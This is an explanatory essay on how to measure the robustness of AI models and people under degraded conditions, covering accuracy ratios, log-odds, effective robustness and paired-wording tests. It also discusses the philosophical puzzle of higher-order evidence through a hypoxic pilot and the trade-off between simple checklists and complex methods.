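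An examiner who tests several degraded conditions can report the average drop or the largest one. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report the largest in *Brittlebench*. They altered benchmark questions with typos, stray punctuation, added background and paraphrases, and took the worst result within each of these four groups. By this measure, typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points across six multiple-choice benchmarks, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4.

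The largest drop is useful to someone who has to plan for the worst, but it tends to grow with the number of conditions tested, even if none of them is harmful. Suppose an examiner tries ten harmless changes, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The lowest of the ten scores will be about three points below the true score on average, and the examiner will report that difference as a drop even though the changes had no effect.

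The other common measure is the ratio of degraded to baseline accuracy, p₁ / p₀. Solver A keeps half of its accuracy in the bad condition and solver B keeps 90%. Rabanser and colleagues use this ratio for their agents and cap it at 1:

robustness = min(p₁ / p₀, 1)

Capping the ratio at 1 hides any improvement. It also makes random error look like a loss, because the cap limits overestimates but not underestimates. If a change has no effect and the uncapped ratio has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the capped ratio will average 0.98. Princeton University's overall robustness score is the equally weighted average of three capped ratios, so an agent with ratios of 1, 1 and 0.7 gets the same score as one with 0.9 on all three.

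### What a ratio leaves in

Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as "independent of raw accuracy", which would allow fair comparisons between agents of different ability. Dividing by the baseline doesn't guarantee that independence.

To see why, we need the log-odds of success, which are

ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A system with 95.3% accuracy gets about 20 answers right for every one it gets wrong, so its odds are 20 to 1 and its log-odds are 3. Suppose that some condition costs every system one unit of log-odds, which means dividing its odds by about 2.72. The table shows what happens to four systems.

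| Baseline accuracy | Degraded accuracy | Drop in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 | 0.92 |
| 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 | 0.68 |
| 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 0.54 |
| 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9 | 0.38 |

All four systems lost the same amount of log-odds, but different measures rank their robustness differently. The weakest system looks most robust by its drop in accuracy, because its accuracy was already low, and least robust by the ratio of degraded to ideal accuracy. Counting errors gives a third ranking, since the strongest system makes two and a half times as many errors as before, while the one that started at 50% makes only about one and a half times as many. Someone who compared the ratios would conclude that ability brings robustness, but the ratios differ only because the systems started at different accuracies.

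The ratio is the better measure for some kinds of damage. Suppose a faulty scanner makes one question in ten unreadable, and nobody can answer those questions. A system that scored 95.3% falls to 85.8%, and one that scored 50% falls to 45%, so the ratio is 0.9 for both. In log-odds, the first loses 1.2 units and the second 0.2, which makes the stronger system look fragile even though both lost the same fraction of questions. An examiner therefore needs some idea of how a condition lowers scores to choose the right measure.

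The choice of measure doesn't always change which solver is more robust. Solver A loses 3.3 units of log-odds between the good and bad conditions, and solver B loses 0.6, so B is more robust by log-odds, as it is by drop and ratio. If A had lost only as much as B, it would have scored 93% in the bad condition instead of 48%.

### Allowing for guesses

A reasoner that answers "yes" to everything always has a ratio of 1. The chance-corrected ratio deals with this by subtracting the score that guessing would earn:

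(p₁ − c) / (p₀ − c)

where c is the accuracy of a pure guesser, such as 50% on yes-or-no questions. For the reasoner that always says "yes", this is zero divided by zero, which has no value. That is the right result, because it had no competence to keep.

The formula follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a reasoner knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

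p = k + (1 − k)c

which rearranges to k = (p − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the k for the degraded condition by the k for the baseline gives the chance-corrected ratio.

Correcting for chance can greatly lower the ratio of degraded to ideal accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the uncorrected ratio is 0.78. On yes-or-no questions, 90% accuracy means knowing 80% of the answers and guessing the rest, and 70% means knowing 40%, so the corrected ratio is 0.5. With four options, the corrected ratio is 0.69.

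The corrected ratio becomes very unstable when the baseline is close to chance. Suppose a model scores 55% on 200 yes-or-no questions at baseline and 52% in noise. Chance is 50%, so the ratio is 2 / 5, or 0.4. Three more points in the noisy condition would raise it to 1, and that change is smaller than the standard error of each score, which is about 3.5 points. The correction also assumes that people guess at random when they don't know the answer, which can be wrong. People who fall for a trap, such as a believable conclusion to an invalid argument, may score below chance, which can make the ratio negative.

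Correcting for chance doesn't remove the influence of baseline ability either. If the systems in the table were answering four-option questions, the corrected ratio would be 0.90 for the strongest and 0.08 for the one that started at 50%, a wider gap than between the uncorrected ratios.

### The area under the curve

Drops and ratios compare two points, but a degradation curve may have many. Averaging the curve's height over the range of severity, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range, uses all of them. If the three conditions are equally spaced and joined by straight lines, solver A averages 72% and solver B about 82%. Dividing by each solver's baseline gives relative scores of 0.75 and 0.95.

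The area under the accuracy curve can distinguish solvers that have identical drops. Of the two solvers that fell from 95% to 55% over five levels of noise, the one that lost eight points at each level averages 75%, while the one whose accuracy held steady until the fourth level averages 83%.

That advantage depends on the five levels being equally far apart. If the step from the fourth level to the fifth were more than eleven times as wide as each of the others, the solver that declined gradually would have the higher average. An area therefore means little unless severity is measured in meaningful units, such as hours awake or decibels of noise.

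For altered text, there is no obvious scale. Golsefid measures severity by how much of the text has changed:

severity = 1 − 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. Adding 50 characters of background to a 100-character question gives a severity of 1 − 200 / 250, or 0.2. Her stability score is then an average of the model's results in which each question counts in proportion to its severity. It isn't an area, but it also sums up a whole range of severity in one number. A model that is right on all the questions with a severity of 0.1 and wrong on an equal number with a severity of 0.4 has an accuracy of 50% and a stability of 20%.

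The amount of changed text is a poor guide to how hard a question has become. Extra background can change many more characters than a few typos do, yet Phi-4-mini scored better with extra background than on the original problems, and far worse with misspellings. The measure is still objective and repeatable, and it works best for comparing milder and stronger versions of the same kind of change.

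Another way to summarize a curve is to report where it crosses a threshold, such as Golsefid's collapse point at 80% of the baseline. The crossing can be very unstable if the curve is nearly flat there. Jiang and Zhai considered reporting the length of line at which a model's agreement between two wordings first fell below 85%. They estimated that a fresh set of 200 pairs at each length would reproduce GPT-5's result only half the time. Even 3,200 pairs at each length would not help much, because GPT-5's curve stays so close to the threshold. For models whose curves fell steeply through the threshold, the same result would recur 87% to 100% of the time.

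### Effective robustness

If nobody knows how a condition can be expected to affect a system with a given baseline, an examiner can find out by testing many systems. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) did this with 204 models that label photographs, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The baseline test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other tests used photographs from different sources, such as video frames. New photographs test generalisation as much as robustness, but the calculation is the same for any degraded condition.

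In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new photographs, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate, but it started ten points ahead, so its higher score on the new photographs is little evidence of robustness.

Their solution is to predict each model's degraded accuracy from its baseline accuracy, and to count only the difference from the prediction:

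effective robustness = p₁ − β(p₀)

Here β(p₀) is the degraded accuracy of a typical system whose baseline accuracy is p₀. To find it, Taori and colleagues plotted the log-odds of degraded accuracy against the log-odds of baseline accuracy for 78 ordinary models, and drew the straight line that fitted best. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the line as

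logit(β(p₀)) = w × logit(p₀) + b

where logit means log-odds, w is the slope and b is the intercept.

In the invented condition that lowers every system's log-odds by one, w is 1 and b is −1. All four systems in the table lie exactly on the line, so the measure correctly gives each an effective robustness of zero, whereas their ratios ranged from 0.38 to 0.92.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fitted a line relating real image models' baseline accuracy to their average accuracy over several sets of new photographs, both in log-odds. The slope was 0.76 and the intercept −1.49. A model with a baseline of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so the line predicts log-odds of 0.76 × 1.39 − 1.49 = −0.44 on the new photographs, or 39% accuracy. For a baseline of 90%, it predicts 54%. If the first model scored 45% on the new photographs and the second 50%, the second would be more accurate, but its effective robustness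 would be about −4 points, compared with about +6 for the first.

Most of the 204 models had little effective robustness. On one set of new photographs, the line accounted for nearly all the differences between the ordinary models. Some models trained on far more photographs scored a point or two above it, but others did not.

A system's effective robustness can improve even as its accuracy under degraded conditions falls. Models trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images scored an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test that took the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But the training had also lowered their baseline accuracy, and therefore the degraded accuracy predicted from it. To catch this, Taori and colleagues also calculate relative robustness, the modified model's accuracy under degraded conditions minus the original model's. On the same test, relative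 robustness averaged −8.5 points for one common design, so the original was more accurate on average.

A system with an effective robustness of zero loses as much as others with the same baseline, which could be a great deal. The measure needs a good number of other systems. With only solvers A and B, the line would pass through both, and each would have an effective robustness of zero.

How robust a model seems also depends on the choice of baseline test. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on another collection, YFCC. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the baseline was ImageNet, while the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust when the baseline was photographs from YFCC. Each group did relatively badly on the other's baseline test, which lowered the predicted score it had to beat.

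They therefore predicted degraded accuracy from both baselines at once, and much of the apparent robustness disappeared. In a similar comparison with another collection of images, the ImageNet models' effective robustness fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. An examiner can make the same mistake by testing a language model's competence with a prompt that happens not to suit it. The measured baseline will be too low, and the model will then seem to cope well with worse conditions.

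Van Dongen and colleagues used the same idea when they adjusted sleepless people's results for their rested performance.

### Using the same problems in every condition

All of these measures are distorted if the degraded condition has harder problems, so the same problems should appear in both conditions. This also makes the result more precise. Suppose a solver gets 90% of 200 problems right at baseline and 80% in noise, with 24 problems going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The standard error of the ten-point drop is 2.5 points. With a different set of 200 problems in each condition, it would be 3.5 points, and the examiner would need almost twice as many problems to reach the same precision.

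Comparing results on matched pairs of problems also shows changes that total scores hide. Jiang and Zhai built their competence-based evaluation around such pairs. A program generates problems about people standing in a line and writes two versions of each. In the second version, it rewords some of the "in front of" statements as "behind" statements and shuffles the order of all the statements. The answer stays the same, and the program can make the line any length.

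To meet their condition for competence, a model must be right on every wording of a problem:

C₀ = C₁ = … = C_K = 1

where each C is 1 if the model answers that wording correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The model must do this for every problem in the family, whatever the length of the line.

With two wordings, every pair of answers is both right, both wrong, or one right and one wrong. If R, D and U are the shares of pairs in these three groups, then

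R + D + U = 1

mean accuracy = R + U / 2

agreement = R + D

With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 scored 77.5% on the original wording and 68.5% on the reworded version. These scores alone imply that the share of pairs with both answers right could be anywhere from 46% to 68.5%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Among valid pairs, those in which both answers were a readable "yes" or "no", the model got both right in 56.8%, exactly one right in 32.7%, and both wrong in 10.5%. Someone who saw only the 77.5% score would overestimate how often the model could solve a problem in both wordings by about 20 percentage points.

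The totals can hide even more. Pooled over all line lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original wording and 72% on the other, but 278 problems went from right to wrong and 314 went from wrong to right, together a third of the pairs. The totals alone would suggest near-perfect robustness.

Not all of those changes were due to the wording. Jiang and Zhai also sent each original question twice and compared the two answers.

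| | Same question twice | Two wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% agreement | 87.9% agreement | 8.5 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.1% agreement | 67.1% agreement | 8.0 points |

GPT-5-mini changed its answer between wordings nearly three times as often as GPT-4.1, but most of that was inconsistency, since it also often changed its answer when the same question was repeated word for word. Rewording added about the same amount of disagreement for both models. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that this only roughly separates the effect of rewording from inconsistency, because they didn't repeat the reworded questions, and a model may answer those less consistently.

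Agreement is not a measure of competence. In one version of the test, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers to 97.8% of pairs about lines of 16 people and was right about half the time, because it nearly always said "yes". Jiang and Zhai therefore correct agreement for chance:

κ = (agreement − e) / (1 − e), with e = q² + (1 − q)²

where q is the share of answers that are "yes". A model that says "yes" to 90% of questions at random will agree with itself 82% of the time, and its κ will be zero. This corrects for a bias towards one answer, but a model can still have a high κ by making the same mistakes in both wordings.

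### What more reasoning changed

Allowing GPT-5.4 to reason before answering raised both its accuracy and the agreement between its answers to different wordings. On lines of 4 to 1,024 people, agreement was 79.2% with no reasoning, 96.0% at low effort, 98.4% at medium effort and 99.4% at high effort. On the longest lines, agreement still fell to 78.0% at low effort but stayed nearly perfect at medium and high effort.

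The separate set of problems about 2,048 people was much harder for it. If nearly all the answers were readable, the published accuracies and agreement rates imply the following split.

| Reasoning effort | Both right | Both wrong | One right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 13.0% | 39.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 50.0% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 57.5% | 11.0% | 31.5% | 68.5% |
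| High | 63.0% | 4.0% | 33.0% | 67.0% |

An examiner who looked only at agreement would choose low effort, even though the model got both wordings wrong on a third of the problems at that setting. The share of problems with both wordings right rose with each increase in effort, but much more slowly than accuracy on the original wording, which reached 94% at high effort. When the model got only one wording right at high effort, it was nearly always the original.

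### What these pairs can't show

Jiang and Zhai point out that a finite test can show that a model breaks their condition, but not that it meets the condition everywhere. The condition is also so strict that a model that got each answer right with 99.9% probability, with independent errors, would have less than a 3% chance of completing 1,800 pairs without a mistake. The share of pairs with both answers right is therefore more informative than whether the model passed.

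They also warn that the problems have a shortcut. The person at the front of the line appears in only one statement, which places them in front of somebody, so a model can answer without working through the chain. Failing such an easy task is informative, but success doesn't show that a model can reason in many steps. Wrong answers also don't show whether a model misread the statements or drew the wrong conclusion from them. The evaluation covers only one elementary kind of reasoning, apart from a smaller example that uses if-then rules.

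A model can also pass a paired test by using a clue that both wordings share. An early version of the program listed everyone's names in the order in which they stood, which gave away the answer. After training on those problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 99% at every length and on both wordings. When the researchers shuffled the names to remove the clue, its scores fell to 62% on one wording and 66% on the other.

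One way to measure robustness with matched problems is to take only the problems a system solved at baseline, since only those successes can be lost, and calculate the share it still solves. Taori and colleagues argue that this share still depends on baseline ability, because a more accurate system is also more likely to be right on the second version of a problem it solved the first time. Suppose one system has a 95% chance of solving each problem on each attempt and another has a 60% chance. If the examiner repeats the test under the same conditions, the first will keep about 95% of its successes and the second about 60%, although neither system has got worse.

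### How much variation comes from the wording

With more than two wordings, an examiner can make a table with a row for each question and a column for each wording, and mark every answer right or wrong. Romanou and colleagues split the variation in such a table into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

The first part is large when a model reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. The second is large when rewording a question often changes whether the model answers it correctly. Their brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. A model that solves 80% of the wordings of every question has a brittleness of 100%, and one that solves every wording of 80% of the questions has a brittleness of 0%, though both are right 80% of the time. Among the models they tested, the highest score was about 50%.

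This score depends on the questions as well as the model. If a model solves 80% of the wordings of each of ten questions, and an examiner adds ten questions it can never solve, its brittleness falls from 100% to 33%. The model hasn't changed, but its success rate now differs greatly between questions. So it makes sense to compare two models' brittleness only on the same benchmark, and even then more of the questions may be impossible for one model than for the other.

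Romanou and colleagues also ran each version of a question only once, so they can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency. They describe the second part as an upper limit on that effect. Their results still give a practical reason to test more than one version, because a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

### Weighting by conditions of use

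None of these scores tells a buyer which reasoner will give more correct answers. For that, the examiner should multiply the accuracy in each condition by the share of the work that will take place in it, and add up the results:

expected accuracy = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights w add up to 1 and each p is the accuracy in one of the n conditions.

If a share b of the work is done in the bad condition and the rest in the good condition, solver A's expected accuracy is 96 − 48b and solver B's is 86 − 9b. The two are equal when 39b = 10, so B does better once the bad share exceeds about 26%. If 20% of the work is done in the middling condition, B does better once the bad share exceeds about 15%. A hospital and a library could therefore sensibly choose different solvers based on the same two curves if their work is split differently across the conditions.

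The 26% break-even share is a rough estimate. With 100 problems in each condition, A's ten-point lead in the good condition has a margin of error of about eight points if we treat the two solvers' scores as independent. A two-point lead would put the break-even share at 6%, and an 18-point lead would put it at 38%. If a buyer expects about a quarter of the work to be in bad conditions, 100 problems per condition are too few to show which solver is the better choice.

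The harm from errors can matter as much as their number. If a mistake in the bad condition does three times as much harm as one in the good condition, B becomes the better choice once more than about 10% of cases occur in the bad condition. If an opponent chooses the conditions, only accuracy in the worst one should count.

### A protocol for testing both

An examiner who wants separate estimates of competence and robustness could proceed as follows.

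1. Name the conditions before the test, including exactly what will get worse. Change one thing at a time, so that a noisy question and a short deadline don't become a single "hard" condition.

2. Find the best baseline. Try several prompts and reasoning budgets, and choose between them on problems that won't be in the test, because a choice made on the test problems would partly reward luck and exaggerate later losses. The wording that an examiner happens to write first may not be the best. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 scored 70.9% on the original statements and 83.8% on the rewritten ones. Using the first figure as the baseline would give a ratio of 1.18. For people, the baseline also needs their full effort, since everyday performance can be far below their maximum.

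3. Check that the changes preserve the answer. If one altered problem in 20 has lost a fact that the solver needs, even a perfect reasoner may drop five points. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of every kind of change, and had three experts check the riskiest kinds, such as deleted words. They found that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Golsefid used automatic checks on every problem and threw out 1,200 of 5,673.

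4. Grade the severity. Use at least three levels, and measure how severe each altered problem turned out to be. Golsefid asked a language model for changes of a given strength but sorted them by the strength she measured, so a change that came out milder than intended counted as mild.

5. Repeat the runs. Give each problem several times in the baseline condition and in every degraded one, which shows how much of the variation is mere inconsistency. People remember problems, so they need fresh ones of matched difficulty, in an order that varies from person to person.

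6. Report the whole curve with its uncertainty. With 200 pairs at each level, Jiang and Zhai's margin of error on a rate of 85% is about five points, which is enough to hide a small loss. Keep all the versions of a problem together when calculating the margin, because they are not independent. Report unfinished answers as well. When Qwen3.5-27B could reason for up to 24,000 tokens, it was right on 100% of the original problems that it finished but on only 87% of all of them.

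7. Weight the results by expected use. Ask the people who will rely on the reasoner how often each condition occurs and what a mistake in it would cost. Publish the accuracy in each condition alongside the weighted score, so that a hospital with a busier night shift can put in its own weights.

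## Choosing methods for a reasoner that may be impaired

A hospital that knows how often its doctors work tired can use their test scores to decide who should cover the night shift. A doctor already on that shift has to choose a method, such as reasoning through a diagnosis in full or following a short checklist. Methods, like people, lose accuracy at different rates as conditions worsen, and the doctor may be impaired while choosing between them.

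Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the case of a pilot. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, describes one who does tricky calculations and becomes confident that her plane has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair people's reasoning while it still seems good to them. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, calls the pilot Aisha and adds numbers. Aisha's gauges and maps make it 99% likely that she has enough fuel, and she has worked this out correctly. But she knows that pilots doing such calculations at her altitude reach the right conclusion only 50% of the time.

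Aisha's knowledge of her altitude is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of her own reasoning. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts this with an updated weather forecast, which may make someone less confident of sun tomorrow without suggesting that they reasoned badly before. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it gives Aisha, unlike someone on the ground with the same figures, a reason to doubt that her calculation was ever sound.

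### The puzzle premise by premise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* presents the difficulty as an argument, using a version of the story in which the readings logically guarantee that there is enough fuel:

1. Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel.
2. After she learns about the risk of hypoxia, her total evidence still entails it.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
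4. So rationality requires Aisha to believe that she has enough fuel.
5. After she learns about the risk, rationality also requires her to suspend judgement.
6. So rationality requires Aisha to violate one of its own requirements.

The first premise is part of the story, and the second is true because her altitude doesn't invalidate any of the readings. The third is too strong, since the axioms of arithmetic entail theorems that nobody has thought of. But Aisha has deduced her answer, so the argument needs only the weaker premise that people should believe what they have correctly deduced from their evidence.

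A small bet tests the fifth premise better than the usual example, which is that Aisha would be reckless to head out over the Pacific. Her recklessness doesn't quite show that she should suspend judgement, because flying on could be reckless even if she should be 99% sure of her fuel. If crashing is 1,000 times as bad as turning back for nothing, she should fly on only if she is more than 99.9% sure. Someone who was 99% sure would happily risk £10 to win £1, but it seems foolish for Aisha to take that bet when half the pilots in her position are wrong. The fifth premise therefore remains plausible even when nobody's life is at stake.

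### The case for losing confidence

Elga argues that Aisha should become much less confident because she has evidence that she reasoned in ways she herself would consider bad. This holds even if the altitude had no effect on her and her calculation was flawless.

Many philosophers hold that Aisha must set aside her fuel calculation when she judges how reliable she is. Otherwise, she could argue that her readings show there is enough fuel, that this was also her answer, and that hypoxia therefore can't have affected her. A pilot who had miscalculated could give the same argument for the wrong answer.

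How far her confidence should fall depends on the risk. If a pilot is right 99% of the time when sound and 50% when impaired, and the chance of impairment is q, her confidence should be

0.99(1 − q) + 0.5q

With a 20% chance of impairment, this comes to about 89%. Aisha's confidence should fall to 50% only because that is the success rate of all pilots at her altitude, including any who are unaffected.

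Thomas Kelly objects that this makes rationality too easy. A pilot who gets the calculation wrong and then lowers her confidence to 50% ends up with the same confidence as one who calculated correctly. Christensen replies that the second pilot was still more rational, because she also got the first step right.

Christensen accepts the puzzle's conclusion. He thinks that Aisha's best response is to lower her confidence, but that even the most rational response can violate an ideal of rationality. Hers violates the ideal of believing what the evidence entails.

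### The case for keeping the conclusion

In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) rejects the fifth premise. She argues that a belief can remain rational even when there seems to be strong evidence that it isn't. Aisha followed a correct rule of inference, and the risk of hypoxia doesn't make that rule incorrect.

Her main argument is that rules for when one rule overrides another lead to a regress. Suppose one rule requires Aisha to believe what she has correctly deduced, and another requires her to give up any conclusion that she probably reached by bad reasoning. When the two conflict, she needs a third rule to determine which takes priority. But she could also have evidence that she is applying the third rule badly, perhaps because of a drug that affects exactly that ability, and she would then need a fourth rule, and so on. The regress stops only if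 she accepts some rule that no evidence about her own reasoning can override. If such rules are possible, a critic can ask why the original rule of inference isn't one of them.

One reply is to exempt the most fundamental principles from this kind of doubt, as Elga does in later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument doesn't apply to some theories that let evidence of bad reasoning undermine a belief.

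Keeping the conclusion also creates a problem. Suppose Aisha does ten such calculations at the same altitude and trusts every answer. She could count ten successes out of ten and infer that hypoxia never affects her. But if each answer has an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about one in a thousand. Sophie Horowitz uses this kind of case to argue that people can't rationally keep a belief while thinking that their evidence probably doesn't support it.

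Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that people who ignore the risk of hypoxia are unreasonable, because the habit is a bad way to gain knowledge or true beliefs. She and Elga can therefore give a flying school much the same advice, although they disagree about whether Aisha's belief is rational in the case where she happens to be right.

### Following a rule and planning to follow it

Schoenfield (2015), in *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy*, explains that both sides can seem right because the best plan to make can differ from the best plan to follow. In Schoenfield's example, someone who always runs half an hour late and needs to leave at 10:30 should plan to leave at 10:00. Leaving at 10:00 would be too early, but planning to do so gets the person out of the house on time.

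To apply this to Aisha, we need a way to score her confidence. One method that meets Schoenfield's conditions is to subtract a person's confidence in the true answer from 1 and square the result. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 99% confident scores 0.0001 if right and 0.9801 if wrong, while someone who is 50% confident scores 0.25 either way.

The table compares two rules. The steadfast rule requires 99% confidence in whatever the readings best support. The calibrated rule requires confidence equal to the pilot's expected success rate of 50%.

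| Average penalty | Steadfast rule | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|
| If the pilot follows the rule perfectly | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| If the pilot plans to follow it at this altitude | 0.49 | 0.25 |

A pilot who followed the steadfast rule perfectly would be 99% confident in an answer that was 99% likely to be true. But a pilot who only plans to follow it will be 99% confident in whatever answer she works out, and that answer will be wrong half the time. So the calibrated rule is the better plan, even though the steadfast rule is better for anyone who can follow it.

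If the pilot's answers are right with probability r, planning to have confidence x in them gives an average penalty of

r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x²

which is lowest when x = r. A pilot who is right 70% of the time should therefore plan to be 70% confident in her answers. Schoenfield proves that the same holds for every strictly proper score, meaning any score on which each set of probabilities expects itself to do best.

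The comparison assumes that hypoxia doesn't stop the pilot from lowering her confidence. If she remembered to lower it only half the time, and otherwise stayed 99% confident, her average penalty would be 0.37. That is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always lowering it, but better than the 0.49 she would get by never lowering it.

Horowitz raises two objections. If plans for forming beliefs are judged by their results, the best plan might include eating a sandwich first, which hardly seems like a principle of rationality. The best plan might also differ from person to person. Both are serious problems for a theory of rational belief, but not for a pilot choosing a method. She should plan to put on an oxygen mask before she calculates. People also differ consistently in how badly sleep loss affects them, so they may well need different plans.

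Schoenfield suggests that "rational" may have two meanings, one for each kind of plan. Bradley (2025) similarly argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism* that words such as "ought" refer to different things in different contexts, so different answers to the puzzle can both be true. For someone choosing a method in advance, the relevant meaning is the one that takes possible failure into account.

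### A checklist and a full calculation

An invented example shows when a simpler method is better. A full calculation has 100 steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. An unimpaired pilot makes a mistake on 1 step in 10,000, and an impaired pilot on 90 in 10,000. A checklist has only six steps, but it omits some details, so it gives the wrong answer in 10% of cases even when followed correctly.

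| Chance of a right answer | Sound pilot | Impaired pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 99% | 40% |
| Checklist | 90% | 85% |

If q is the chance that the pilot is impaired, the full calculation is right (99 − 59q)% of the time and the checklist is right (90 − 5q)% of the time. The checklist is therefore right more often when the chance of impairment exceeds one in six.

A pilot who is probably unimpaired can still do better with the checklist. At a 25% chance of impairment, the full calculation is right about 84% of the time and the checklist about 89%. This is because the calculation is nine percentage points more accurate than the checklist when she is unimpaired, but 45 points less accurate when she is impaired.

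The 40% figure makes sense only if there are more than two possible answers, such as a number of litres. On a yes-or-no question, a pilot who knew her impaired answers were right 40% of the time could reverse them and be right 60% of the time. She should also switch to the checklist at a lower risk of impairment if mistakes in the calculation can leave her short of fuel over the ocean, while mistakes with the checklist mostly make her turn back unnecessarily.

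### Simple prediction formulas

A simple method is usually somewhat less accurate in good conditions, but the difference can be surprisingly small. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared several ways of making a prediction from the same information. One is to ask an experienced judge. Another is a weighted sum, which multiplies each piece of information, such as a test score, by a weight and adds the results. A statistician can choose the weights that best fit past cases. The simplest alternative is to put all the scores on the same scale, make sure that a higher score always points towards the same outcome, and weight them equally.

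The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with actual outcomes. The results for the fitted weights come from cases that were not used to fit them.

| | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by staff | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

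Equal weights did better than the average judge every time, and better than fitted weights on both sets of students. Each student set had only about 100 people, so the fitted weights partly reflected chance features of those cases. The psychiatric data covered 861 patients, which may be why fitted weights did better than equal weights there.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explain this pattern in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). The average squared error of a prediction method has three parts:

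error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample of cases. Noise is the variation that no method could predict. A formula with fixed equal weights may have a large bias, but its variance is low because it doesn't estimate any weights.

For example, suppose equal weights have a squared bias of 9 and no variance, while fitted weights have no bias and a variance of 900 / n, where n is the number of past cases. Noise adds the same amount to both errors, so the figures here omit it. With 50 cases, the fitted weights have an error of 18, twice that of the equal weights. With 100 cases, the two errors are equal, and with 400, the fitted weights have an error of 2.25.

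Gigerenzer and Brighton also discuss take-the-best, a rule that ignores most of the information. To guess which of two cities is larger, someone using it checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city is the national capital, and stops at the first clue that distinguishes the cities. In earlier tests on 20 data sets, fitted weights were right on 77% of the comparisons used to fit them and take-the-best on 75%. On new comparisons, take-the-best was right 71% of the time, equal weights 69% and fitted weights 68%.

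Dawes, and Gigerenzer and Brighton, compared methods given limited data, so their results don't show how well tired or hypoxic people use simple rules. A tired doctor can misread a test score whichever formula they use. The results do show that a simple rule can work nearly as well as a complex one in good conditions. When it does, even a small risk of impairment is enough to justify using it.

### When complex methods win

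Complex methods become a better choice as the number of past cases grows, provided that future cases resemble the past ones. A formula fitted to thousands of patients may still fail if the hospital starts treating a different population.

Complex methods also gain more when some information matters far more than the rest. Suppose a prediction uses two unrelated clues. If the ideal weighted sum gives one clue twice the weight of the other, predictions made with equal weights correlate 0.95 with the ideal predictions. If it gives one clue ten times the weight, the correlation falls to 0.77.

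A weighted sum can't represent some relationships. For example, two drugs may each be safe alone but dangerous together, so a checklist that scores them separately will miss the danger. Adding a question about the combination would fix this, but a checklist with a question for every exception is no longer simple.

Finally, a complex method is worth using if someone or something else can carry it out reliably. Aisha can radio her figures to the ground and ask a rested colleague to do the calculation. She could still misread a gauge, but the result would no longer depend on her arithmetic.

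### Felt and measured impairment

The pilot in the checklist example would do best to use the full calculation when sound and the checklist when impaired. She would then be right 99 − 14q per cent of the time, more often than with either method alone. To do this, she would need to know whether she was impaired.

In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) tested whether how people feel matches how well they perform. They had 48 healthy adults spend eight, six or four hours a night in bed for two weeks, or go without sleep for three nights. On six hours or less, attention and working memory got steadily worse. By the end of the two weeks, some of the losses were as large as those after two nights without sleep.

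Participants rated themselves sleepier at first, but their ratings then rose only slightly while their performance kept falling, so they seemed not to notice the growing effect of the later short nights. The ratings also didn't differ reliably between people on six hours of sleep and people on four, although those on four performed worse.

Van Dongen and colleagues concluded that the participants were largely unaware of their increasing deficits. This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the sleepiness ratings show, because someone can feel no sleepier than yesterday and still notice more mistakes. A researcher could test awareness directly by asking people to predict their scores before each test.

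Hypoxia may be even harder to notice. Elga quotes an aviation magazine's warning that a hypoxic pilot can feel more confident and relaxed than usual. *A pilot test of the effect of mild-hypoxia on unrealistically optimistic risk judgements* (Gilbey, Mundel and colleagues, 2010) found some evidence that people judged risks more optimistically at a simulated altitude of 8,000 feet, but said a larger study was needed. AVweb's *Every Breath You Take* describes a pilot who mismanaged his fuel at 21,000 feet and nearly died, and warns that pilots at higher altitudes may have only minutes or seconds in which they can still respond.

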